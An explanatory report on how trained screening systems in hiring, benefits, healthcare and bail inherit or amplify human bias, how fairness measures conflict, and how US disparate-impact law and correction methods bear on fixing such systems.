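An agency can record group membership to check its decisions without using it to make them. Without that record, nobody can measure a gap between groups directly. Helsinki's records didn't include ethnicity, so Kanninen's team had an assistant classify names as Nordic or foreign on first impression, which inevitably puts some people in the wrong group. Applicants may still reasonably object to having their group recorded, because they may not trust the agency with the information, and a leak or a change of government could expose them to harm.

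Meurs and Puhani could detect the essay's effect on women only because the examination records included a form of address, such as Mr or Ms. The records contained no information on migration, so the researchers could not test whether an essay on common culture also disadvantaged immigrants.

In Gothenburg, personnel staff kept the full applications and gave the managers making the decision only the anonymous forms, and researchers later matched the two. An agency that uses a model can do the same by storing group membership in a separate file that only the people who test the model can open, so the scoring system has no access to it.

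## How does human bias get into a trained screening system?

A model trained on past cases can pick up bias in several ways, even if the data does not record applicants' groups. The labels may record biased decisions or measure the wrong thing, outcomes may exist only for the people officials selected, or the examples may include too few members of a group. These problems can bias a model in different directions, and under some conditions a model trained on biased officials' records favours the group those officials treated worse.

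### Labels that record biased decisions

In the 1980s a British medical school had many more applicants than places, so it developed a computer program to sort them. The program learned from the admission files of earlier years, when people had made the choices, and it discriminated against women and people with an immigrant background. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) recounts the case and quotes the British Medical Journal, which said of the bias that the program was "merely reflecting that already in the system".

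*Recovering from Biased Data* (2019) describes this kind of error formally, with a biased hiring manager as one example. The errors go in one direction: the manager marks some suitable members of one group as unsuitable, but never the reverse. Suppose 50 of every 100 applicants in each group are suitable, and the manager wrongly marks down one in five of the suitable minority applicants. The recorded rate for the minority is then

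recorded rate = true rate × (1 − error rate) = 0.50 × 0.80 = 0.40

A model fitted to these records predicts that 50 percent of majority applicants are suitable but only 40 percent of minority applicants. Collecting more records would not help if the manager keeps making the same errors. The usual accuracy test would not reveal the problem either. Developers compare the model's predictions with the labels on past cases they set aside, but those labels contain the same errors, so a prediction of 40 percent looks correct.

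### Hasty choices as training data

If people discriminate more when they hurry, a model trained on hurried choices should be more biased than one trained on careful choices. Agan, Davenport and colleagues (2023), in *Automating Automaticity*, developed this argument for websites that use people's past choices to decide what to show them first. They model the chance that someone chooses an item *s* as

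Pr(choose *s*) = e^v / (1 + e^v), where v = u(s) × (1 − b_f × g_s)

Here u(s) is how much the person would value the item after careful thought. The term g_s is 1 if the item comes from a member of another group and 0 if it comes from the person's own group. The team assumes that the bias, b_f, is larger for fast choices than for slow ones.

Suppose an item's value is 1, and the bias against another group's items is 0.1 in slow choices and 0.4 in fast ones. People choose the item 73 percent of the time if it comes from their own group. If it comes from another group, they choose it 71 percent of the time when they choose slowly and 65 percent when they choose fast. An algorithm that records only choices can't distinguish bias from lack of interest, so it ranks the other group's items too low. It ranks them even lower if it learned from fast choices.

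The formula has a flaw when an item's value is negative. At a value of −1, the same fast bias raises the chance of choosing the other group's version from 27 to 35 percent. Any own-group item that people choose less than half the time has a negative value in this formula, and participants in the team's experiments chose fewer than one in five of the films they saw. The argument would still work if bias subtracted a fixed amount from the value.

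To test the prediction, the team asked 981 Americans to choose four films from a list that showed three at a time. Each film came with a real review under a randomly assigned name that suggested the reviewer's race and sex. Participants in the rushed group had five minutes, were told that this was not much time, and saw a clock that counted down in milliseconds. Those in the unrushed group had 15 minutes and a clock that counted in minutes. Unrushed participants chose films recommended by someone of their own race or sex about 1 percentage point more often than other films. For rushed participants, the difference was about 3 points.

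The team then trained one model on the rushed choices and another on the unrushed ones, and used both to rank films for the same set of other participants. The model trained on rushed choices ranked own-group recommendations 2.7 places above the others, compared with about 1 place for the other model.

In a second experiment, with 753 white men, own-group preference was 0.8 points in the unrushed arm and 0.5 points in the rushed arm, neither statistically significant. Yet the model trained on rushed choices favoured own-group films by 3.3 places, and the one trained on unrushed choices by 1.9. Agan and colleagues take this as a sign that an algorithm can show bias too small to detect in the choices themselves. That may explain why both models were biased, but not why the one trained on rushed choices was more biased, since haste did not measurably increase the bias in people's choices. Each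 experiment trained only one model per arm, so the gap between the models could be due to chance differences in the training data.

A larger test may settle this. *Automating Automaticity: Online Lab Experiments* (Agan, 2025) is a registered plan to repeat the experiment with 3,200 white men and give some of the rushed participants only one minute.

The team also audited two Facebook algorithms without access to their inner workings. News Feed orders posts from a user's friends, and People You May Know suggests new friends. In a survey of 300 users, people reported thinking more carefully about adding a friend than about reacting to a post. The team asked 662 American users to share their screens and rate how much they wanted to see each post at the top of their feed. Among posts that users wanted to see equally, News Feed ranked those by friends of the user's own race 1.2 places higher than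 those by other friends. The team detected no such bias in People You May Know among 436 users, and could rule out an own-group advantage of more than about 0.2 places.

The pattern was similar among 200 users in India, where the team compared Hindus and Muslims. News Feed favoured the user's own religion by 1.1 places, and the team again detected no bias in People You May Know, though that estimate was less precise. These audits fit the theory, but the two algorithms differ in other ways besides how carefully people make the underlying choices. Users also rated different things in the two audits, namely how much they wanted to see a post and how familiar they were with a suggested friend.

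None of these studies involved choosing employees or deciding benefits claims, so applying their findings to those decisions is an inference. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2023) give a general reason to make it in *The Inversion Problem*. They argue that a model trained to imitate experts, including people who screen résumés, predicts what an expert does in the moment, not what the expert would conclude on reflection. They cite evidence that radiologists may make up to 25 percent more errors at the end of a shift than at the beginning, and they know of no medical algorithm that accounts for this.

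The assumption that haste makes officials more biased is the weaker step in this argument, because the evidence on workload is mixed. An agency that records when officials made each decision could test whether haste leads to a more biased model by training one model on decisions from its busiest weeks and another on decisions from its quietest, then comparing the two models' bias.

### How a cut-off enlarges a small gap

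The model in the two-district example tripled the officials' gap, and a smaller bias can grow even more. Suppose reviewers approve 50 percent of applications from one group and 45 percent from an equally qualified second group. The model can infer each applicant's group from proxies, and nothing else in the records predicts approval, so it gives everyone in the first group a 0.50 probability of approval and everyone in the second 0.45. If the agency sets the cut-off at 0.48, it selects everyone from the first group and nobody from the second, which widens the gap from 5 percentage points to 100.

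This happens because the reviewers' decisions also varied within each group, for reasons missing from the records, such as a reviewer's mood or a well-phrased answer. Because of that variation, 45 of every 100 applicants from the second group got through. The model averages out the variation, leaving only group membership to distinguish applicants. *Predictive Biases in Natural Language Processing Models* (2019) calls this kind of effect overamplification and distinguishes it from bias in the labels or the sample because it arises when developers fit the model.

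Real applications contain other information, which usually makes the effect less extreme. Suppose test results and experience spread each group's predictions in a bell curve around its previous average, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. A cut-off of 0.48 would then select 66 percent of the first group and 27 percent of the second. That 39-point gap is still about eight times as large as the reviewers' gap.

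The gap also depends on the cut-off. In the simpler example, a cut-off of 0.40 would select everybody and one of 0.55 would select nobody, so neither would produce a gap. If the agency instead held a lottery in which each applicant's chance of selection equalled their score, the gap would stay at 5 points, but few agencies would want to defend that method to a rejected applicant.

### Outcomes that exist only for people who were hired

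An agency can avoid copying its officials' choices by training a model to predict job performance. But it can observe performance only for the people it hired, a problem known as selective labels. Rambachan and Roth (2019), in *Bias In, Bias Out?*, show that a model trained on the hires of biased officials can favor the group those officials were biased against.

Suppose all the applicants for a job look the same on paper, and an official learns more about them at the interview. In each group, a third of the applicants have a 30 percent chance of doing well, a third have a 60 percent chance and a third have a 90 percent chance. The average is 60 percent in both groups. The official hires majority applicants whose chance is at least 50 percent, but holds minority applicants to a standard of 80 percent. The agency then trains a model on the paper records and the applicant's group. What the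 model predicts depends on the label and on whose cases the agency includes:

| What the model predicts | Whose cases it learns from | Majority score | Minority score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good performance | People the official hired | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| The official's decision to hire | All applicants | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| Hired and performed well, counting everyone else as a failure | All applicants | 0.50 | 0.30 |

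If the standard were 50 percent for everyone, the two groups would have equal scores in each row. Because minority applicants face a higher standard, they score higher than the other group if the model predicts performance among people the official hired, and lower if it predicts either of the other outcomes. Rambachan and Roth call the first result bias reversal and the second bias inheritance.

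Their proof of reversal splits the model's prediction for a given kind of applicant into two parts:

predicted performance = average performance of all such applicants + average advantage of those hired

The hired applicants' advantage is whatever made them more promising than others with the same record. If the official raises the standard for a group, only its most promising members are hired. Their advantage is therefore larger, which raises the system's prediction for everyone in the group.

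Reversal depends on several conditions:

- The official must use information that the data lacks. If the official chose only from the paper records, minority hires would be no more promising than other minority applicants with the same record, and a higher standard would not raise the group's score.
- The performance label must be fair. If supervisors recorded one in five successful minority hires as failures, the minority score in the first row would fall from 0.90 to 0.72, which is below the majority's 0.75.
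- The discrimination must take the form of a higher standard. Rambachan and Roth acknowledge that other kinds, such as stereotyping or judging one group less accurately, may have different effects.
- The data must identify the group, either directly or through proxies. If proxies identify it only partly, the effect of the officials' bias on the gap between the groups' average scores can go either way.

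The model in the first row favours minority applicants, but it isn't fair or accurate. A cut-off of 0.80 would select every minority applicant and no majority applicant, although the two groups are equally able. Only 60 percent of those selected would do well, not the 90 percent the model predicted. Reversal can also hurt a group that officials tried to help. If officials had hired every minority applicant while keeping the 50 percent standard for the majority, the minority score in the first row would have been 0.60 and the majority score 0.75.

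The same reasoning applies to checks on benefit claims, where bias usually means that officials investigate one group more. Suppose that in each group, a third of claims have a 10 percent chance of containing an overpayment, a third have a 20 percent chance and a third have a 60 percent chance. Investigators check every minority claim, but only those majority claims with at least a 20 percent chance. They find overpayments in 40 percent of the majority claims they check and 30 percent of the minority ones. A model trained only on the checked claims would therefore rate majority claims as riskier. If the agency also included the unchecked claims and treated them as correct, the majority rate would fall to about 27 percent, and the model would rate minority claims as riskier. The way an agency fills in missing data can therefore determine which group it investigates more. A later section covers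 similar questions about training data in US tax credit audits and Amsterdam's welfare model.

Rambachan and Roth illustrated their results with records of New York City's stop-and-frisk programme from 2008 to 2013. They took stops in which police had searched someone and removed some of the searches to simulate officers with different degrees of bias against Black people. They also hid the officers' stated reasons for each stop from the final model, to represent information available to officers but missing from the data. As the simulated bias increased, a model that predicted contraband among the people searched placed fewer Black people in the riskier half, while models that predicted either of the other two outcomes placed more there. The exercise confirms that the theory works with realistic data. But because the bias was artificial, it does not show that any system in use has reversed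 its makers' bias.

Both results could occur in a single hiring process. An official who screens paper applications has much the same information as a model would, and the obvious label is whether the official invited the applicant to interview, so the model is likely to inherit the official's bias. After interviews, officials know things that aren't in the records, and the agency can eventually use job performance as the label, so reversal becomes possible. But supervisors' ratings may also be biased, and an agency would need to check for that before relying on reversal.

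### A label that measures the wrong thing

Sometimes the label is accurate but differs from what the agency cares about. In 2019 Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues described a commercial algorithm that American hospitals used to find patients who would benefit from a programme of extra care. It used insurance claims to predict each patient's medical costs for the following year, and its data excluded race. Patients with scores in the top 3 percent automatically qualified for consideration.

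The algorithm predicted costs about equally well for both races. Among patients with a middling score, later care cost an average of $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for white patients. But care for Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than care for white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, so Black patients had to be sicker to get the same score. If equally sick patients had received equal scores, the Black share of those who qualified automatically would have risen from 17.7 to 46.5 percent.

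Black patients' care may cost less because they have more trouble reaching a doctor or taking time off work, because they trust doctors less, or because doctors treat them differently. Only the last is bias by the people providing care. The algorithm would have produced the same disparity whatever the mix of causes, so an agency can build a discriminatory system even if none of its staff discriminate.

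Obermeyer's team then trained new models on the same kind of data with different labels. In the highest-risk group, 14.1 percent of patients were Black when the model predicted total costs, compared with 26.7 percent when it predicted flare-ups of chronic illness. The team and the manufacturer tried a label that combined health and costs, which reduced the racial gap in illness at a given score by 84 percent. Doctors, who made the final decision on enrolment, had corrected only a little of the bias. Black patients made up 19.2 percent of those enrolled, and the figure would have been 18.3 percent if doctors had chosen at random among patients with similar scores.

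Public agencies are also tempted to predict what they can easily measure, but even a model that predicts it perfectly can misjudge people. A personnel office might use length of service as the label for a good hire because it has the dates on file. If women leave one department early because their colleagues treat them badly, a model trained on that label would rate women as poor prospects there. A benefits office that used past spending on home help as a measure of need would underestimate the needs of people who had struggled to get any.

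### Too few examples from a group

The best-known failure of a trained hiring system is an experimental recruiting tool at Amazon, from an earlier generation of software that learned weights for individual words. Dastin (2018) reports in *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* that the company began work in 2014 and built 500 models for different jobs and locations. The models scored applicants from one to five stars, using patterns in ten years of résumés, mostly from men.

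By 2015 Amazon had realised that its résumé-screening tool was not treating men and women alike for technical jobs. The tool marked down graduates of two women's colleges and résumés that contained the word "women's", as in "women's chess club". It also favoured verbs more common on male engineers' résumés, such as "executed" and "captured". Engineers made the models neutral to the specific terms they had found, but this did not guarantee that the models would not discriminate in other ways. The company had disbanded the team by early 2017.

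Besides being biased, the tool often recommended unqualified people almost at random. It is unclear how much the tool influenced hiring. Dastin's five anonymous sources, who knew the project, said recruiters looked at its recommendations but never relied on them alone. Amazon said its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates.

A shortage of women in the data need not lower women's scores by itself, though people often explain the bias that way. Suppose 900 men and 100 women apply for jobs, and a company hires 90 of the men and 10 of the women. A model that predicts the chance of getting hired would find the same rate, 10 percent, for both sexes. A model that measures how closely an applicant resembles past hires would favour men, because nine out of ten past hires were men. *Study of the influence of a biased database* (2025) therefore goes too far in claiming that any hiring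 decision inferred from a sample with few women will systematically disadvantage them. Dastin does not specify which outcome Amazon's models predicted, so their bias may have come from biased past choices, from scoring applicants on their resemblance to a mostly male group, or from both.

Mistakes are more likely for a group with few records in the training data. With a true hiring rate of 10 percent, chance would typically shift the observed rate by about 3 percentage points among 100 women but only 1 point among 900 men. That error could favour women or hurt them. Harm to the smaller group is more predictable when the same fact means different things in different groups, as career gaps did in an earlier example. If the model gives that fact a single weight, the weight will mostly suit the larger group, which supplies most of the data.

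*Proxy Fairness* (2018) lists two related problems. People who label examples make more mistakes with rare cases because they are less familiar with them. For instance, an official who has seen few foreign degrees may misjudge their worth. Records can also go out of date, so data that fairly described applicants ten years ago may misrepresent today's applicants.

### How a system shapes its own training data

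Once an agency uses a model, the model influences the records that will train its successor. *Proxy Fairness* notes that people tend to choose what appears near the top of a list, so small biases in the original order can grow. Agan and colleagues saw the first step of this process in a third film experiment. Rushed white men favoured own-group recommendations by about 1 percentage point when the films appeared in random order, and by about 4 points when a model trained on earlier rushed choices set the order. The team did not train another model on these choices, but such a model would have had a larger bias to learn from.

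In hiring, a similar cycle could develop if officials read applications in order of score and stopped once they had enough people to interview. The lowest-scoring applicants would count as rejected even though nobody had read their files.

Using job performance as the label would not necessarily end the cycle. Bias reversal requires officials to choose partly on information that the model lacks. If the model alone selects applicants, the few it selects from a low-scoring group will be no more promising than their records suggest, so their performance will not raise the group's scores. The agency gets no performance data for the kinds of applicants the model never selects, so it cannot find out that their scores are too low.

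## Can a biased system be corrected, and by what measure of fairness?

An agency can usually make a biased screening system treat groups more equally, once it has decided what should be equal. It might want the same share of each group to pass the screening, or the same share of blameless people in each group to avoid being flagged. When the predicted outcome is more common in one group than in another, an imperfect system can't meet all such aims at once. The corrections also have drawbacks, and US law restricts some of them.

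### Measures of fairness from one table

Suppose a benefits office uses a model to flag claims for investigation. It receives 1,000 claims from each of two groups, and a later audit of every claim shows which ones the office overpaid.

| Outcome | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged and overpaid (true positive) | 120 | 60 |
| Flagged but correct (false positive) | 80 | 40 |
| Not flagged but overpaid (false negative) | 80 | 40 |
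| Not flagged and correct (true negative) | 720 | 860 |

Most measures of fairness compare the groups on some fraction of these numbers.

| Measure | Calculation | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | flagged ÷ all claims | 20% | 10% |
| False positive rate | false positives ÷ all correct claims | 10% | 4.4% |
| False positive share | false positives ÷ all claims | 8% | 4% |
| False discovery rate | false positives ÷ all flagged claims | 40% | 40% |
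| True positive rate | true positives ÷ all overpaid claims | 60% | 60% |

Equal selection rates protect a group's overall share of jobs or investigations. This is the only measure in the table that doesn't depend on the audit, so it appeals to people who distrust the audit.

The false positive rate matters most to claimants whose payments were correct. In group A the office investigates one in ten of them, and in group B fewer than one in twenty. The false positive share is the same 80 and 40 people divided by everyone in their group. It is the risk for a member who doesn't yet know whether her claim contains a mistake, and it depends partly on how common mistakes are.

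Equal false discovery rates protect the people the model flags. If flags were wrong more often in one group, investigators who trusted all flags equally would be too suspicious of the people flagged in that group.

Another measure, calibration, applies to the score used to flag claims. A score is calibrated across groups if claims with the same score are equally likely to be overpaid in each group. This protects claimants because officials do not have to guess what a score of 0.3 means for each group. The table has no scores, but treating "flagged" and "not flagged" as the only two scores gives a rough check. Among flagged claims, 60 percent were overpaid in each group. Among unflagged claims, 10 percent were overpaid in group A and 4.4 percent in group B, so this two-level score is not calibrated.

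Calibration is always relative to the label being predicted. The hospital algorithm described earlier predicted costs about equally well for Black and white patients but understated how ill Black patients were. A calibrated score can also reproduce past discrimination, which was one worry about Austria's model for job-seekers.

In hiring, applicants want to be selected, so the worst mistake for them is a false negative, in which a qualified person is rejected. Equal true positive rates protect qualified applicants by giving them the same chance of being selected whatever their group.

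### The four-fifths rule

US employment guidance looks at selection rates. The impact ratio is a group's selection rate divided by that of the most selected group. Under the four-fifths rule, a ratio below 0.8 points to adverse impact, but only if the difference is also statistically significant. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, give the test as

z = (s₁ − s₂) ÷ √[q(1 − q)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

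where s₁ is the selection rate of the most selected group, s₂ is the rate of the group in question, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of applicants, and q is the selection rate of the two groups combined. The difference is significant if z is at least 1.96. If the groups really had equal chances, a difference that large in either direction would occur about 5 percent of the time.

Suppose an agency advances 60 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women. The impact ratio is 0.75, below the four-fifths threshold, and the difference is statistically significant (z = 2.1), so both tests indicate adverse impact. If the agency advances 24 of 40 men and 18 of 40 women, the ratio is still 0.75, but the difference is not significant (z = 1.3). With 10,000 applicants of each sex and selection rates of 60 percent for men and 55 percent for women, the difference is significant (z is above 7), but the ratio of 0.92 passes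 the four-fifths test.

The ratio also depends on which outcome the agency counts. In the benefits example, 80 percent of group A and 90 percent of group B avoid investigation, a ratio of 0.89, which would pass. But members of group A are twice as likely to be investigated. The rule suits decisions that select people for something they want, and applying it to investigations can make a large disparity look small.

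Pooling jobs can hide disparities too. Bommasani's team tested each job separately, as the guidance requires, and found adverse impact in some jobs that used games from the testing company pymetrics, even though the pooled ratios passed. But when hundreds of jobs are tested, some will fail by chance, so the team also reported results corrected for multiple tests.

### Where US law stands

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act is the main federal law against employment discrimination. In *Griggs* in 1971, the Supreme Court held that it covers practices that look neutral but fall more heavily on one group, whatever the employer intended. Congress added this kind of liability to the statute in 1991. A case now has three steps:

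1. The applicant shows that a particular practice causes a disparate impact by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin.
2. The employer can defend the practice by showing that it is job-related and consistent with business necessity.
3. The applicant can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an equally effective practice with less impact.

The four-fifths rule comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, not from the statute. The guidelines, which four federal bodies adopted in 1978, also explain how employers can validate a test, meaning prove that it measures what the job requires.

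The statute has not changed, but the federal government has largely stopped enforcing this part of it. Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026) reports that a 2025 executive order led the Justice Department and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, to drop disparate impact enforcement. In September 2025 the EEOC announced that it would end investigations based on disparate impact alone, according to a letter from House Education and Workforce Committee Democrats.

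The Justice Department's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (Office of Legal Counsel, June 2026) went further, calling the Uniform Guidelines unconstitutional. It reads Title VII as presuming that employers' practices are job-related, so that only irrational or arbitrary ones create liability. The opinion still allows statistics as evidence of intentional discrimination, and it does not address age discrimination, which a different statute covers.

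According to the law firm Husch Blackwell, former equal employment officials object that the opinion contradicts Title VII and Supreme Court precedent and relies heavily on a concurrence by Justice Scalia that no other justice joined. As of summer 2026, no court had considered the opinion's new reading, according to the National Law Review.

The EEOC also plans to withdraw the guidelines that contain the four-fifths rule. National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026) gives target dates of November 2026 for the final rule and January 2027 for it to take effect. The proposal went to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*, but there was no sign of a final rule by early December. Withdrawal would remove the official method for defending a test but leave the liability in place, and private plaintiffs and state agencies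 could still bring claims.

Derek Mobley sued the software company Workday in 2023, alleging that its AI tools screened out applicants by age, race and disability. A federal judge has allowed him to represent other applicants aged 40 or over on the age claim, according to Law360's *AARP Backs Disparate Impact Theory In AI Hiring Bias Suit*.

Benefit claimants have less protection than job applicants. Title VII covers only employment, while Title VI of the same act covers programmes that receive federal money, including many state-run benefits. In December 2025 the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its Title VI rules. The law firm Ogletree Deakins describes similar changes at the departments of Agriculture, Transportation, the Interior and Labor.

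### Why the measures conflict

In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica examined COMPAS, a tool that scores criminal defendants' risk of reoffending. Among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have a high-risk rating. The tool's maker, Northpointe, replied that a high-risk rating was about equally reliable for both races. Both were right. As Chouldechova showed in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017), the two findings are linked by an identity:

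FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR

- FPR is the false positive rate.
- p is the base rate, the share of the group for whom the predicted outcome occurs.
- PPV is the positive predictive value, the share of flags that are right, or 1 minus the false discovery rate.
- TPR is the true positive rate.

The proof only requires counting. In a group of N people, pN have the outcome, and the model correctly flags TPR × pN of them. PPV is the share of flags that are correct and 1 − PPV the share that are wrong, so the number of wrong flags is TPR × pN × (1 − PPV)/PPV. Dividing this by the (1 − p)N people without the outcome gives the false positive rate, and N cancels out.

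In the benefits example, PPV and TPR are both 0.6 in each group, but the base rates are 0.2 and 0.1:

Group A: 0.2/0.8 × 0.4/0.6 × 0.6 = 10%

Group B: 0.1/0.9 × 0.4/0.6 × 0.6 = 4.4%

Only the first fraction differs, and it is enough to make the false positive rate 2.25 times as high in group A.

The office could force the false positive rates to match, but another measure would then have to differ between the groups. If it lowered group A's rate to 4.4 percent and kept PPV at 0.6, the model would catch only 53 of that group's 200 overpayments instead of 120. If it raised group B's rate to 10 percent and kept TPR at 0.6, the model would wrongly flag 90 people in that group instead of 40, and 60 percent of its flags there would be wrong.

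In the COMPAS data, 51 percent of Black defendants reoffended within two years, compared with 39 percent of white defendants. With equal PPV and TPR for both groups, the identity gives a false positive rate about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants. The actual gap was larger, mainly because the tool flagged a higher share of reoffenders among Black defendants than among white defendants.

At about the same time, Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved that a calibrated score generally can't also have the same average for reoffenders in both groups and the same average for non-reoffenders in both groups. The conflict disappears if the base rates are equal, because the first fraction in Chouldechova's identity is then the same for both groups, or if prediction is perfect, because neither group then has any false positives. The conflict is small when the base rates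 are close. With base rates of 20 and 19 percent, the false positive rates would differ by a factor of only 1.07, which few agencies could detect.

None of this is peculiar to software. An investigator who picks files by hunch produces the same four outcomes, so the same arithmetic applies.

### When the labels are biased

The identity holds for whatever labels the agency uses, but p is then the recorded base rate, which may be wrong. Suppose that in the benefits example the office really overpaid 100 claims in each group, but biased auditors also recorded 100 correct claims from group A as overpaid. The records still show base rates of 20 and 10 percent, so unequal false positive rates seem unavoidable if flags are to be equally reliable for both groups. But the true base rates are equal, so a model that predicted real overpayments could satisfy every measure.

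The existing model is also much less fair than it looks. Suppose it flags 60 of group A's real overpayments and 60 of the invented ones. Then 140 of its flags in group A are wrong, not the 80 shown in the office's records. The true false positive rate in group A is 15.6 percent, and 70 percent of the group's flags are wrong, compared with 40 percent in group B. An office that checked only its own records would conclude that the flags were equally reliable for both groups.

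An agency therefore needs evidence that the base rates really differ before it accepts a gap as mathematically necessary. It could have investigators check a random sample of claims without knowing the claimants' groups. Requiring equal selection rates avoids the problem because it doesn't rely on the label, but it also ignores any real differences between groups. Chouldechova calls fairness "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one". Choosing among these measures means deciding who should bear the mistakes.

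### Three places to correct a model

Developers can correct bias in the training data, in the training itself, or in the resulting decisions. *Evolved Sample Weights for Bias Mitigation* (2025) gives examples of each, including weights on training cases, a second model trained to infer people's group from the first model's predictions, and new thresholds for an existing score.

Reweighting changes how much each training case counts, and Amsterdam used it on its welfare model. A common rule is

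weight = (share of cases from the group × share of cases with the label) ÷ share of cases with both

In the earlier two-district example, officials invited 40 of 100 majority applicants and 20 of 100 equally qualified minority applicants. Half of all applicants belong to the minority and 30 percent of all applicants were invited, but only 10 percent are invited minority applicants, so each of these gets a weight of 0.5 × 0.3 ÷ 0.1 = 1.5. Each invited majority applicant gets 0.75. Rejected applicants get 0.875 in the minority and 1.17 in the majority. With these weights, the invitation rate is 30 percent in both groups and both districts. The district no longer helps predict an invitation, so a model without the group column gives everyone the same score instead of widening the officials' gap.

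Reweighting works with almost any model, but *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) notes that such methods often lack strong guarantees about how much they will reduce accuracy.

Constrained training builds fairness into what the model tries to achieve. Developers can have it minimise

error rate + λ × gap between groups

where λ (lambda) sets how much the gap matters. Suppose one version of a model makes mistakes in 10 percent of cases and has a gap of 12 percentage points, while another makes mistakes in 12 percent and has a gap of 2 points. With λ at 0.5, the totals are 0.16 and 0.13, so training favours the second. With λ at 0.1, they are 0.112 and 0.122, so it favours the first. In effect, the agency decides how many extra mistakes it will accept to narrow the gap. According to *Statistical and Structural Approaches*, this approach typically gives the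 best balance of accuracy and fairness. But it requires control over training, which an agency that buys a finished product may not have.

The third method changes the thresholds but not the model. Suppose the benefits office raises the threshold for group A, so that the model flags 106 of its claims instead of 200. Of those 106, 70 were overpaid and 36 were correct. The false positive rate falls to 4.5 percent, almost the same as in group B. The office spares 44 people an unjustified investigation but misses 50 more overpayments. Total mistakes rise only from 160 to 166 per 1,000 claims, so overall accuracy barely changes, despite a large change in who bears the mistakes. The true positive rate in group A also falls to 35 percent, compared with 60 percent in group B.

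The office could have equalised the rates by investigating more blameless people in group B, but that would have helped nobody in group A. Some corrections also fail to help the worse-off group. *Software Fairness Dilemma* (2025) cites a comparison in image recognition where methods narrowed gaps by making results worse for every group. In another comparison, covering images and text, methods harmed the best-off group without helping the worst-off. An agency should therefore check each group's results before and after a correction, not just the gap.

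If the labels are biased, an apparent loss of accuracy can also mislead. The reweighted hiring model matches the officials' past choices less well, but it treats equally qualified applicants more equally. However, *Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness* (2026), which used intensive-care records, cites earlier work finding that bias in the data is nearly impossible to remove by changing only the training or the final decisions. In the hospital example, replacing the label with one that included health removed most of the racial gap in illness.

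### Which corrections the law allows

Setting separate thresholds for different groups is the easiest correction to apply and the most likely to be illegal. The 1991 ban on such thresholds in employment tests does not cover benefits, but a government that treats claimants differently by race must meet the strictest constitutional test.

Reweighting and constrained training use group membership only while the model is learning, so the finished model can apply the same rule to every applicant. But their legal status in the United States is uncertain. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), New Haven had discarded the results of a firefighters' promotion exam because white candidates had done better. The Supreme Court held that the city needed a "strong basis in evidence" that keeping the results would have made it liable for disparate impact.

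An agency that corrects a model before anyone applies can argue that it takes nothing away from people who have already passed. But the Office of Legal Counsel maintains that even a neutral measure is intentional discrimination if its purpose is to change the racial balance. On that view, reweighting for race would be hard to defend. The EEOC also withdrew its 1979 affirmative action guidelines with effect from 6 July 2026, so employers can no longer defend against a discrimination claim by showing that they relied on them in good faith, as Venable's *EEOC Rescinds Affirmative Action Guidelines* (2026) explains.

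The safest legal course is probably to fix a bad label or drop a criterion that doesn't predict good work, because the agency can justify either change without referring to any group's results.

### When the population changes

A correction that works on last year's applicants may not work on next year's. *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* (Asiaee and Aryan, 2026) analyses what happens when only the base rates change, meaning the share of each group that has the predicted outcome. Within each group, people with the outcome look the same in the data as before, and so do people without it.

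They prove that true and false positive rates then stay the same, so a model that had equal error rates keeps them. The selection rate does not stay the same, because

selection rate = p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR

Suppose two groups both have a base rate of 0.2, a true positive rate of 0.6 and a false positive rate of 0.1. The model flags 20 percent of each. If a change in the benefit rules confuses one group more and raises its base rate to 0.3, the model flags 25 percent of that group, and the share of those flags that are correct rises from 60 to 72 percent. The two groups' selection rates and false discovery rates no longer match, although the model has not changed. Asiaee and Aryan also show that a useful model can have equal selection rates before and after such a change only if the shifts in the two groups happen to offset each other.

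When base rates change, one proposal is to estimate the new rates from recent cases whose outcomes are still unknown, then reset each group's threshold. In tests on synthetic and partly synthetic data, this restored equal selection rates with little loss in performance. The method relies on the assumption that only the base rates have changed. If an economic crisis leaves many good workers with career gaps, a gap no longer predicts performance as it did before, and even equal error rates may not last.

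*Where to Intervene?* (2026) tested a different kind of change by training models on synthetic records, which imitate real ones to protect people's privacy but distort the data somewhat. Corrections to the final decisions remained reliable, while corrections to the data or the training were more fragile. The study did not test a new population, so it is only indirect evidence about next year's applicants.

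Adding data from elsewhere is not a reliable fix either. *Investigating Data Interventions* notes that differences between the new source and the population the model will serve can cancel out the benefit of a larger sample.

*Where to Intervene?* recommends two corrections for preserving accuracy, both of which adjust decisions according to each person's group. A US employer could not legally use them to equalise test results by race or sex, however well they worked.

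## When have algorithms chosen more fairly than people?

Researchers have compared algorithms with judges, shop managers and recruiters on the same kinds of cases. The algorithms usually predicted better, and in several comparisons they also selected more women or minority candidates than people did. But one common type of hiring model selected better candidates while choosing far fewer Black and Hispanic applicants. None of these comparisons covers benefit claims, and most of the hiring evidence comes from private firms.

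### Bail in New York City

The best-known public-sector comparison involves judges who decide whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) trained a model on New York City arrests from 2008 to 2013. State law required judges to consider only whether the defendant would return to court, so the model predicted whether a released defendant would miss a court date, which the paper calls "crime" for short. The model used the charge, the criminal record and the defendant's age, but not race.

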